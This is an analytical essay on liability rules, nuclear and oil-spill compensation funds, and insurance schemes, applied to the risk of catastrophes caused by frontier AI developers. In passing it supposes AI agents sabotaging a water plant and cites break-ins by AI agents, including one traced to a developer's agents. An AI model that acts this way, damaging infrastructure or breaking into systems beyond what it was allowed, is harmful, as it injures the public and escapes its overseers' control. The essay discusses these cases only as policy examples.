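### Why limiting joint liability may have saved lives

American states began to limit joint and several liability in the 1980s, and the two main studies of these limits found fewer accidents. One might have expected more, because Landes and Posner's model implies that making every careless party liable for the whole loss gives all of them a strong reason to take care.

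Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, examined birth records from 1989 to 2001 in states whose liability laws had changed. They counted a state as limiting joint liability if a defendant had to be at least half responsible before it could owe the whole loss. After such a reform, Caesarean sections fell by about 7% and preventable complications, such as excessive bleeding, by about 13%. Complications that a doctor can't prevent, such as a baby lying the wrong way round, did not change, as one would expect if doctors had become more careful. Newborns' scores for general condition did not change either.

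Caps on damages for pain and suffering had the opposite effect, raising Caesareans by about 5% and preventable complications by 6%. Currie and MacLeod argue that a cap reduces what every defendant owes, whereas limiting joint liability changes who pays. Suppose a jury finds a doctor 60% at fault for a $1 million injury and the hospital, through its nurse, 40%. Under joint liability, the family can collect the full $1 million from the hospital, which must then seek the doctor's share from the doctor. After the reform, the hospital owes only $400,000, so the family has a strong reason to pursue the doctor.

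Doctors rarely pay such claims themselves, because insurance usually covers them, and insurers set premiums by specialty and area rather than by the doctor's own record. But settling a malpractice claim puts the doctor's name in a national data bank that hospitals can search. The reform may have worked mostly by making it more likely that the person who made the mistake was the one named.

Caesareans are harder to interpret, because a doctor earns roughly twice as much for one as for a normal delivery. Currie and MacLeod argue that many were unnecessary, so doctors who took more care performed fewer.

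States often adopted several reforms together, which makes their effects hard to separate. About 60% of births in states with a cap on pain and suffering also fell under a significant limit on joint liability. When Currie and MacLeod tested each reform alone, their estimates of how limiting joint liability affected complications hardly changed, but their estimates for the caps did. Their best check uses reforms that courts struck down. A new law covers only later births, so it should not affect doctors before it takes effect. When a court strikes a law down, the old rule applies again even to cases that began earlier, so doctors could have reason to change their behaviour beforehand. The data fit both predictions.

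*Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, a review of such studies, reports similar results from different records. Iizuka used hospital discharge records from 1994 to 2007 and found fewer preventable complications after limits on joint liability, and more of them after caps on punitive damages.

Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, then asked whether the pattern held outside medicine. They used all American death certificates from 1981 to 2004 except those for car crashes, which many other laws affect, and drug overdoses, which rarely lead to lawsuits. The remaining deaths were mostly from falls, drownings, suffocations and fires, and totaled about 17 per 100,000 people a year. These deaths fell by 2.8% after a state limited joint liability, or by 3.4% when the analysis accounted for other reforms.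 If every state had limited it, there would have been 1,400 to 1,700 fewer deaths a year.

Reforms less than two years old cut deaths by about 2%, and those more than five years old cut them by 4.6%. Deaths fell among children under six and people over 64 but hardly changed among people of working age. Carvell and colleagues think landlords and others responsible for buildings may have done more to prevent falls.

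Their model explains why the direction could go either way. Under joint liability the rich defendant expects to pay for everyone and takes too much care, and the others take too little. Splitting the bill according to fault gives the others more reason to be careful. A rich defendant also gains by bringing the others into court to show that they share the blame, and that costs them time and money even if they are too poor to pay damages. Whether total care rises depends on how the parties' mistakes combine:

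- If each party's carelessness does its own separate damage, splitting the bill gives everyone the right incentive.
- If one careful party is enough to prevent most of the harm, as when either a builder or a supervisor could catch a fault, splitting leads to too little care.
- If one careless party is enough to cause most of the harm, as with mechanics servicing an aircraft, splitting leads to more care than is worthwhile.

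For AI, the effect of limiting joint liability depends largely on which of these cases describes the harm. A criminal's request that gets through only because the developer's training and the host's filter both failed is an example of the middle case, where limiting joint liability would probably weaken safety.

The result for accidental deaths is less solid than the one for births. Rubin and Shepherd, in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, also studied accidental deaths not involving cars and found no significant effect of limiting joint liability. Carvell and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the fact that Rubin and Shepherd included overdoses, while they themselves allowed for a separate trend in each state. Both choices are defensible, but it is a concern that the finding depends on them.

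Rubin and Shepherd also suggest that lower liability could reduce deaths by making medicines and safety equipment cheaper, and because people who expect less compensation may take more care. Deaths fell about as much outside hospitals as overall, which counts against better medical treatment as the cause but doesn't rule out people taking their own precautions, such as fitting a handrail.

In both studies, the victims generally knew whom to sue. The reforms changed how much each known defendant paid, so they are poor evidence about what would happen if the law made three rival AI developers jointly liable for a disaster that nobody could trace to one of them. They are relevant, however, to the chain of firms behind a single model. *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety*, a review of economic theory on building fires, suggests joint liability where one party can monitor the others,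 as a main contractor can monitor its subcontractors, and separate shares where the parties act independently. A developer has some power to monitor a host that serves its model under contract, but almost no power to monitor a stranger who downloads the model's parameters.

### What carries over to AI developers

In nearly all these cases, harm fell when a rule made the party controlling the risk bear more of the cost of its own conduct, and rose when a rule made that party bear less. Who had to pay mattered more than the total amount. The changes reported as percentages mostly lie between about 3% and 20%. They come from adjustments to existing rules, so they don't measure the effect of liability compared with none at all, but they suggest that any single reform is unlikely to remove most of a danger.

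The finding about parent companies probably transfers best to AI. It concerns large firms, and the effects were strongest in publicly traded ones. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, and so is Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Superfund bills, like the bill for an AI catastrophe, are large, uncertain and far in the future, yet companies still reacted when a court made them easier to avoid. An AI liability law that held only the subsidiary liable would give developers a reason to put their riskiest products in subsidiaries. AI companies might respond differently, though, because a disaster traced to a famous AI company could ruin the parent's reputation even if the parent were not legally liable, whereas a toxic leak mostly hurts the neighbours.

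Texas drillers are a reasonable comparison for the small firms that modify openly released models. They are numerous, some have very little money, and an insurance requirement might well push out the riskiest and move business to firms with better records. But drillers need a state licence and work at known sites, while anyone can retrain a downloaded model without permission or a fixed workplace, so regulators would be most likely to miss the firms that most need insurance.

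The success of the fuel tank insurers is harder to copy for AI. They could learn which tanks were dangerous from thousands of leaks, each from a tank with an owner and an address, but no insurer has a record of AI catastrophes to learn from. In the three-developer example, the chance of getting through ten years without a disaster is about 89% if nobody buys the safeguard and about 97% if all three developers do. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be almost no evidence of whether a levy or a liability law had worked, even though the safeguard prevents three quarters of the expected harm.

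Researchers would also lack a comparison group. Akey and Appel's data covered 6,953 parent companies in regions with different rules. AI has only a handful of leading developers, and each serves the same models to every state from the same computers. If Illinois changed its law, a developer would probably not build a separate, safer model for Illinois, so its conduct in other states would change too, and those states could not serve as the comparison.

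Speed is another difference. If landlords took more than five years to respond fully to a change in liability, AI developers might release several generations of models before court rulings changed their behavior. Developers have better lawyers than most landlords and could react sooner, as investors did in the Bestfoods case. But those investors were reacting to a clear question before a single court, and the law on AI harm is much less clear.

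Smaller incidents could supply some of the missing evidence. Break-ins by AI agents happen often enough to count, and a government could compare their frequency before and after a new rule if developers reported them honestly. The American government penalises plants for false reports to its emissions register but not for high figures. Plants therefore have much less reason to hide their emissions, which is partly why economists trust the register. A similar register for AI incidents would probably collect better data if developers did not have to pay more for each incident they disclosed. Using the same incidents to set punitive damages or bonds would conflict with that approach.

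## The record of insurance pools and of the AI insurance market

The nuclear industry is worth studying because American law makes reactor owners pay for each other's accidents. Oil companies, insurers and vaccine makers finance similar funds. Serious nuclear accidents, like AI catastrophes, are too rare for researchers to judge a rule change by comparing the number of accidents before and after it. The cover that private insurers have offered for AI so far suggests how much the market would supply without such laws.

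### The nuclear scheme, layer by layer

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when most people in the debate assumed that nobody would build commercial reactors without a limit on their liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that a reactor's owner must accept all liability for damage to the public, which lawyers call channelling. Victims do not have to work out whether the owner, a contractor or the maker of a faulty valve caused the accident. After a severe release of radiation, the owner also gives up most of its legal defences.

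The owner of each nuclear plant buys $500 million of private liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies and the only seller. In 2025 the pool charged a site with one reactor about $1.1 million a year on average, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If the damage exceeds that cover, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme pay retrospective premiums, which fall due only after an accident at one of the reactors. Each reactor's share is the same, wherever the accident happened.

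| Layer | Who pays | Most it can pay per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private cover | The plant's insurer | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums of up to $158 million a reactor | All reactor owners | $15.0 billion |
| 5% surcharge on those premiums | All reactor owners | $0.75 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides | No set amount |

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the private layers at about $13.5 billion, which is out of date. Owners pay at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so collecting the full amount would take nearly seven years. Owners owe nothing above the cap, and the Act names no source for further compensation.

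Splitting the cost of an accident equally gives a single owner little reason to be careful. Suppose a precaution costs $500,000 a year and cuts one reactor's yearly chance of a very large accident by one in 10,000. The industry would save an average of $1.6 million a year in retrospective premiums, but the owner who paid for the precaution would save only about $17,000. Owners have other reasons to avoid accidents, including the value of the plant. The scheme mainly gives each owner a reason to care about the safety of the other 94 reactors, since an accident at any one of them could cost the owner $166 million for every reactor it owns.

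Some people credit this with making reactors safer. In a newsletter essay, Reddy argues that the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, its own inspection body, partly because owners saw that someone else's negligence could cost them money. American Nuclear Insurers also sent out its own safety engineers. The explanation is plausible, but the institute dates from 1979, the year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That accident frightened the public and led regulators to tighten their rules. Every large American reactor is in the scheme, so there are none outside it to compare them with.

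The safety record doesn't settle the question either. No accident has cost more than the first layer could pay. If each of 95 reactors had a one-in-10,000 chance a year of an accident exceeding that layer, the chance of getting through 40 years without one would be about 68%. At one in 100,000, it would be about 96%. A record with no such accident is therefore likely at either rate, although the second is ten times lower.

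The evidence on compensation is stronger. At Three Mile Island, insurance cover was available by the time Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Adjusters advanced money for living expenses, and some families returned what they did not spend. The insurers reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. They paid about $71 million in total, though the last lawsuit did not end until 2003.

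Critics call the cap a subsidy. The Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has done more than $90 billion of damage to the public. If one American reactor did that much damage, the owners would pay about $16 billion and leave $74 billion to Congress or the victims. Supporters answer that victims have a secure source of money and that the cap has cost taxpayers little so far. This does not really answer the objection, because the subsidy is the expected accident costs above the cap, even if no such accident has happened yet. If each reactor had a one-in-100,000 chance a year of a $90 billion accident, the subsidy would be worth about $740,000 a year per reactor, or two thirds of the private premium for a site with one reactor.

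The same cap would weaken incentives far more in AI if the chance of catastrophe is close to that in the three-developer example. In that example, a $16.3 billion cap would cut a careless developer's expected yearly bill of $400 million by about $335 million. The $200 million safeguard would then save the developer only $49 million.

Reactor owners also insure each other's property. After Three Mile Island, regulators worried that an owner might be unable to pay to clean up its own site, and they now require at least $1.06 billion of cover for this. The only current provider is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes NEIL as critical to the industry's success in regulating itself. NEIL is probably the best precedent for developers insuring each other, but an important limit is that it insures property at the plant, so its members know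 whose accident it was.

### Funds for unknown and bankrupt wrongdoers

Oil spill funds can pay for harm even when the polluter is unknown. Congress financed the American fund mainly with a tax on each barrel. The fund pays for cleanup when nobody can find the spiller or the spiller does not pay, and it can later seek repayment from the spiller. Many other countries belong to the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which collect money from companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea. These funds can pay for a spill from an unknown ship if the claimant proves that the oil came from a tanker.

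This is the closest existing rule to what victims of untraceable AI harm would need. Under a similar rule, a town whose water plant an AI agent had sabotaged would have to show that an AI agent was responsible, but not whose agent it was. That would be harder than recognising oil on a beach, and the trigger for a catastrophe bond raises the same difficulty.

State guaranty associations offer a precedent for dealing with bankrupt wrongdoers. When an American insurer fails, the association in each state pays its policyholders' claims up to a limit, then collects the money from the other insurers there, usually in proportion to their premiums. This has the same weakness as other apportionment by market share, because a large, cautious insurer pays more towards other companies' failures than a small, reckless one.

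The vaccine fund deals with doubt about whether a vaccine caused an illness, rather than about which company made it, which is usually known. Congress created the fund in 1986, after rising liability costs had driven manufacturers out of the market. As *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* describes, a tax on every dose finances it, and claimants benefit from rebuttable presumptions that the vaccine caused their injury. About 60% of its awards are settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury.

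A similar fund would suit harm that can be measured only across all victims. In the earlier fraud example, it could pay every victim 23% of her loss, so that the payments add up to the harm AI caused. The fund would need an estimate of that total, but no victim would have to prove that AI caused her own loss.

None of these arrangements lowers a company's payment when it takes more care. Most of the pressure to be safe comes from others, such as nuclear and ship inspectors, insurance supervisors and the officials who license vaccines. A fund for AI victims modeled on these arrangements without comparable supervision would compensate people but deter almost nobody.

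### When insurance makes clients safer

Trout asks when insurers do some of this supervision. Insurance weakens a client's reasons to be careful, but insurers can counter this by inspecting clients, charging careful ones less, refusing cover, paying for safety research and lobbying for stricter laws. Insurance reduces harm when these measures outweigh the loss of caution.

In Trout's analysis, this is most likely where clients took too little care before they were insured. A post by Trout for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, gives fire insurance as an example. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, but the owner gains nothing from protecting them. An insurer that covers the whole street does gain, because it has fewer claims to pay. AI safety research has the same problem, since a technique that one developer pays for can also make its rivals' models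 safer.

Trout expects insurers to do the most good with catastrophes that harm people who aren't a company's customers. A company that sells a faulty product loses customers, so it already has a reason to improve. Other victims can't take their business elsewhere, and managers tend to underestimate disasters they have never seen. However, insurers have the data to understand small, frequent accidents rather than catastrophes.

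Whether insurers achieve anything then depends on the client, the risk, the kind of insurer and how insurers compete. Trout concludes that insuring the leading AI developers could do a lot of good but won't by default. The law would have to require cover for catastrophes but not for routine losses, and encourage the single specialised insurer described earlier.

The historical examples are mixed. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the dangers of electricity, and its standards spread widely. But Trout also cites insurers that charged too little in order to win business, failed to cooperate, or helped clients avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, credits an insurers' research institute with contributing to a 90% fall in American road deaths per mile over the twentieth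 century. The institute opened only in 1959, and better roads and hospitals must have played a large part.

The road example may still be consistent with the finding that compulsory car insurance raised deaths, because insurers cannot see how people drive but can influence how manufacturers build cars by publishing crash test results.

### What insurers offer for AI

Most insurers have not yet declared whether they cover AI losses, and some exclude them, according to a study described in Hinton (2026), *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. Two RAND researchers read insurers' filings with state regulators, along with incident databases, lawsuits and state laws. People in the industry use the term silent cover for policies that neither promise nor refuse to pay for such losses.

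Insurers are increasingly refusing to cover AI damage. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, state commissioners had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI damage by April 2026. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions during the year. Insurers may not use the exclusions they have approval for, so probably far fewer businesses have lost cover than these figures suggest. The next round of renewals should show how many have.

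A few insurers do offer cover for AI risks. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it tested itself, and Beazley asks clients how they govern their AI before covering them. According to CSIS, the highest limits on such policies are $25 million to $50 million per client. OpenAI has reportedly been able to buy about $300 million of cover in total.

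Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, AI Central reports. Insurers worry more about a fault in a model that many clients share, which they cannot price. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
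| Highest limit on a new AI policy, per client | $25 million to $50 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover | About $300 million |
| Largest single-company loss that Kalinich thinks insurers could absorb | $400 million to $500 million |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion |
| Nuclear scheme, per accident | About $16.3 billion |
| Assets plus cover needed before a developer in the example buys the safeguard | $67 billion |

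The exclusions matter to victims of untraceable harm because they affect the victims' own insurance. A city's property policy normally pays for a wrecked water plant whoever wrecked it, so the city does not need to trace the damage to anyone. An AI exclusion could remove that protection. In American law the insurer usually has to prove that an exclusion applies, so the city would do better if nobody could tell whether AI was involved. It would do worst if investigators could show that an AI agent had done the damage but not whose agent it was, because its insurer would not pay and it would not know which developer to sue.

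*Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that exclusions could also spread suddenly after a disaster. When insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, borrowers could no longer meet the insurance terms in their bank loans, which stopped major building projects and grounded aircraft. The government then agreed to share insurers' terrorism losses. The programme brought insurers back, but the report also cites evidence that it made insurers or their clients less careful because it does not charge for its support in advance.

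CSIS draws on the terrorism and nuclear precedents. It wants Congress to prepare a layered federal backstop for AI losses that strike many companies at once, and to introduce it in stages. It also proposes three measures that would come before or alongside the backstop: a national database of AI incidents modelled on the one pilots use to report near misses, a working group of state and federal officials on exclusions, and licensed organisations to check companies' AI controls. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests adapting the data collection behind the terrorism programme to price hypothetical AI disasters.

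Measuring the risk before promising government money is sensible, because promising the money first would repeat the weakness of the terrorism scheme. But CSIS is mainly worried that businesses will stop adopting AI if they can't insure it. A backstop designed to prevent that would protect the companies that use AI and their insurers. It would help the victims of an untraceable attack only if its terms covered losses for which no company was liable.

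*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a system that would require developers to buy private liability insurance, with an industry pool covering recurring losses short of a catastrophe and the government reinsuring extreme ones. The nuclear pool, by contrast, pays only for accidents too large for private insurance. Members of Stetler's pool would learn faster because they would have claims to study every year. The nuclear pool uses the industry's money for the losses a single company is least likely to be able to pay.

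### Making rivals pay for a bankrupt developer

Ben Gil Friedman, a law student who was a research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, takes the guaranty associations as a model. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when one leading developer causes a catastrophe it cannot fully pay for, the others should have to pay the rest. Each would pay according to its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from measures such as its computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI.

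The main aim is to make developers police each other. Suppose A and B can pay any bill, C has $20 billion, and A and B would split whatever C could not pay of a $100 billion disaster. C's carelessness then costs A and B an average of $320 million a year between them. If C bought the $200 million safeguard, A and B would together save $240 million and C would save $60 million, before counting the safeguard's price. The combined saving of $300 million is the full value of the harm prevented and exceeds that price, so all three could gain from a deal in which C buys the safeguard.

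They might not make it. C would contribute at most $60 million, which leaves $140 million. A and B would each save only $120 million, so neither would pay that much alone, and each would like the other to pay. They would have to agree to share the cost and then check that C had installed the safeguard. Friedman expects such agreements to include shared safety tools, common standards and outside audits. This seems more achievable for a handful of firms than for thousands of farms along a river.

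Cooperation is also less of a problem here than under Segerson's group charge, because the three firms together pay for each dollar of harm once instead of three times. Firms that cooperated would take only the precautions that were worth their cost.

Friedman considers the worry that developers will be careless if rivals pay for part of their disasters. The simplest answer is to make the others pay only after the responsible firm has lost everything, as a guaranty association does. C would then lose its $20 billion whether or not the others paid, so its incentive to be careful would not change. But Friedman doubts that bankrupting the firm is always wise, because it might be close to a safety breakthrough, or its staff and models might pass to someone less scrupulous. Alternatives include having the others start paying above a fixed sum, and treating their money as a loan that the responsible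 firm must repay.

Untraceable harm is a much bigger gap in the scheme, as Friedman partly acknowledges. The other firms pay only what is left over after a court holds one firm liable, and a court usually cannot do that when the disaster is untraceable.

A legislature could close the gap by applying the tanker rule to AI developers. Once victims proved that the harm came from some member's model, all the members would share the loss. If investigators traced 60% of disasters to a single firm and the three firms split the losses from the rest equally, the safeguard would save a developer that could pay in full about $220 million a year. That is $20 million more than the safeguard costs, so each of the three would buy it.

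The margin is thin, and a developer could eliminate it by becoming harder to trace. If a careless developer that could pay in full kept worse logs, and investigators could therefore trace only 40% of its disasters, its expected bill would fall from $400 million to about $347 million a year. The safeguard would then save it only $180 million. The law would need a penalty for missing records, perhaps a larger share of the loss, as under Washington's DES rule. Friedman's formula would not help, because buying a safeguard changes none of the quantities in it.

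### A mutual owned by the developers

In September 2026, Trout, Kvist and Dattani proposed in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that frontier AI developers jointly own an insurer that would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research. They argue that courts are too slow and ill-equipped to manage the risk, and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers when the industry needs expert investigations.

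All three have a commercial interest in the idea. Kvist and Dattani are co-founders of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Kvist is chief executive and Trout works. AIUC writes standards for AI agents, audits them and supplies the risk models that insurers need, so it would probably gain from rules that made insurance more important. Neely (2026) reports in *AIUC $40m* that the company has raised $40 million. Kvist used to work on products at Anthropic and sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, and Dattani sits on the board of METR. Trout states that AIUC did not pay for the research behind the longer article on regulation by insurance.

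*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author is Trout, describes the mutual in more detail. It would be a not-for-profit group insurer, with NEIL as a model. Ordinary insurers and reinsurers would contribute expertise but would not be expected to supply most of the money. Catastrophe bonds, residual liability and a government guarantee could sit above or beside the mutual. The paper's co-authors include people from insurers, brokers, OpenAI and Anthropic, none of whom necessarily endorses all of it.

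A mutual could make large amounts of cover much cheaper. In the example, separate bonds would cost the three developers $10 billion a year. One shared fund of $67 billion would cost a third as much, and it could replace the bonds because two disasters in the same year are very unlikely if the firms' risks are independent. With retrospective premiums, members would set aside no money until a disaster happened. Each would then owe about $22 billion, or a little over $3 billion a year if it could pay over seven years, which is slightly longer than reactor owners get.

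Equal payments after the event would not make anyone careful, as the nuclear figures show. The mutual could improve safety only through risk-based charges, inspections and the threat of expulsion. Expulsion could be a strong threat, but only if the law banned uninsured firms from training the most capable models.

The nuclear comparison makes the proposal look better than it should in one respect. When American nuclear plant owners set up their inspection body, many were local monopolies that lost nothing by telling each other what had gone wrong. AI developers compete with each other, and a review of a serious incident might reveal how a model was trained. Friedman points to the insurance mutuals that large American law firms run despite competing for clients. But a law firm reveals less to its competitors by explaining how it missed a filing deadline than a developer does by handing over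 its test results.

A mutual might be better than a court at tracing harm. If the mutual pays the victims, a developer that admits finding evidence against itself in its logs risks only higher premiums and some embarrassment. The mutual could also require every member to keep logs and search them after a disaster. This would allow records to be matched within days, using the same method that identified OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face break-in.

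Victims would still need a rule that compensated them when the responsible developer could not be found, because ordinary liability cover would pay nothing. If the mutual's terms instead covered any harm from a member's model, victims would be paid even if no one knew which member was responsible. Tracing would then matter only for setting premiums and disciplining careless members.

Such a rule would create a conflict of interest. The mutual would owe the victims only if a member's model caused the harm, so every member would gain from blaming an outsider. Since the members would hold most of the evidence, someone independent would have to judge it.

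### Rivals, absentees and shared flaws

Both schemes involve agreements between competitors, which antitrust law restricts. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would survive the rule of reason, under which judges weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. The greater danger may be a mutual insurer that uses safety standards to shut out newcomers. If the law required insurance and only established developers sold it, they could decide who could compete with them.

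Government supervision is the usual remedy. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, proposes following the model of FINRA, whose binding rules for American stockbrokers need government approval. It notes that every major American AI developer except xAI already belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates work on risk.

Membership of the forum is voluntary, which would not work for an insurance pool. Suppose a voluntary pool charges every member $250 million a year, and a careful member causes $100 million of expected harm while a careless one causes $400 million. The careful member has a strong incentive to leave. The pool then has to charge the others more, and the next most careful member leaves too. Charging members according to their risk slows these departures but doesn't help with a firm that never joins, and that firm would still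 benefit from the pool's safety research.

A compulsory pool must define who has to join, and the nuclear scheme shows how much money can depend on the definition. Reactors below 100 megawatts pay no retrospective premiums. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors counts as a single reactor, so after an accident elsewhere it would owe up to $166 million instead of nearly $1 billion. Any AI pool would need a similar threshold, probably based on the computing power used in training, and developers would have a reason to stay just below it. As training methods improve, models below the threshold would become more dangerous.

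Foreign developers are harder to reach. A government could make joining the pool a condition of selling to its residents, which would cover a Chinese company that charges Americans for access to its models but not one that publishes a model for anyone to download. Nuclear countries have tried pooling across borders, with modest results. They adopted a convention on extra compensation in 1997, but it came into force only in 2015. It would add at most about $57 million after an American accident, compared with $16.3 billion from the domestic scheme.

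Open-weight models therefore create a problem for any pool that pays for untraced harm. If members had to pay for every AI disaster whose source nobody could find, they would also pay for harm done with outsiders' models, which would give developers more reason to stay out. If victims instead had to prove that a member's model was responsible, many could not. If none of the open-weight developers in the earlier example had joined, a pool that covered all untraceable harm would spend a third of those payments on harm done with outsiders' models. That may be acceptable for the sake of certainty, but members would have to be unable to leave.

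The hardest objection is that the pool's members may fail together. After a reactor accident in Pennsylvania, owners in other states can still pay, whereas a flaw shared by A, B and C could cause three disasters in a month and $300 billion of claims, with no uninvolved member left to help. Even a single disaster could cut the value of every AI company just when the pool asked them for money. Residual liability would be more vulnerable than a mutual that already held money, because it collects nothing until the disaster. Spreading the payments over several years, as the nuclear scheme does, would help companies that were temporarily short of cash, but not those that had permanently lost their customers. To cover a shared flaw, the pool would need backing from the government or from investors with little else invested in AI.
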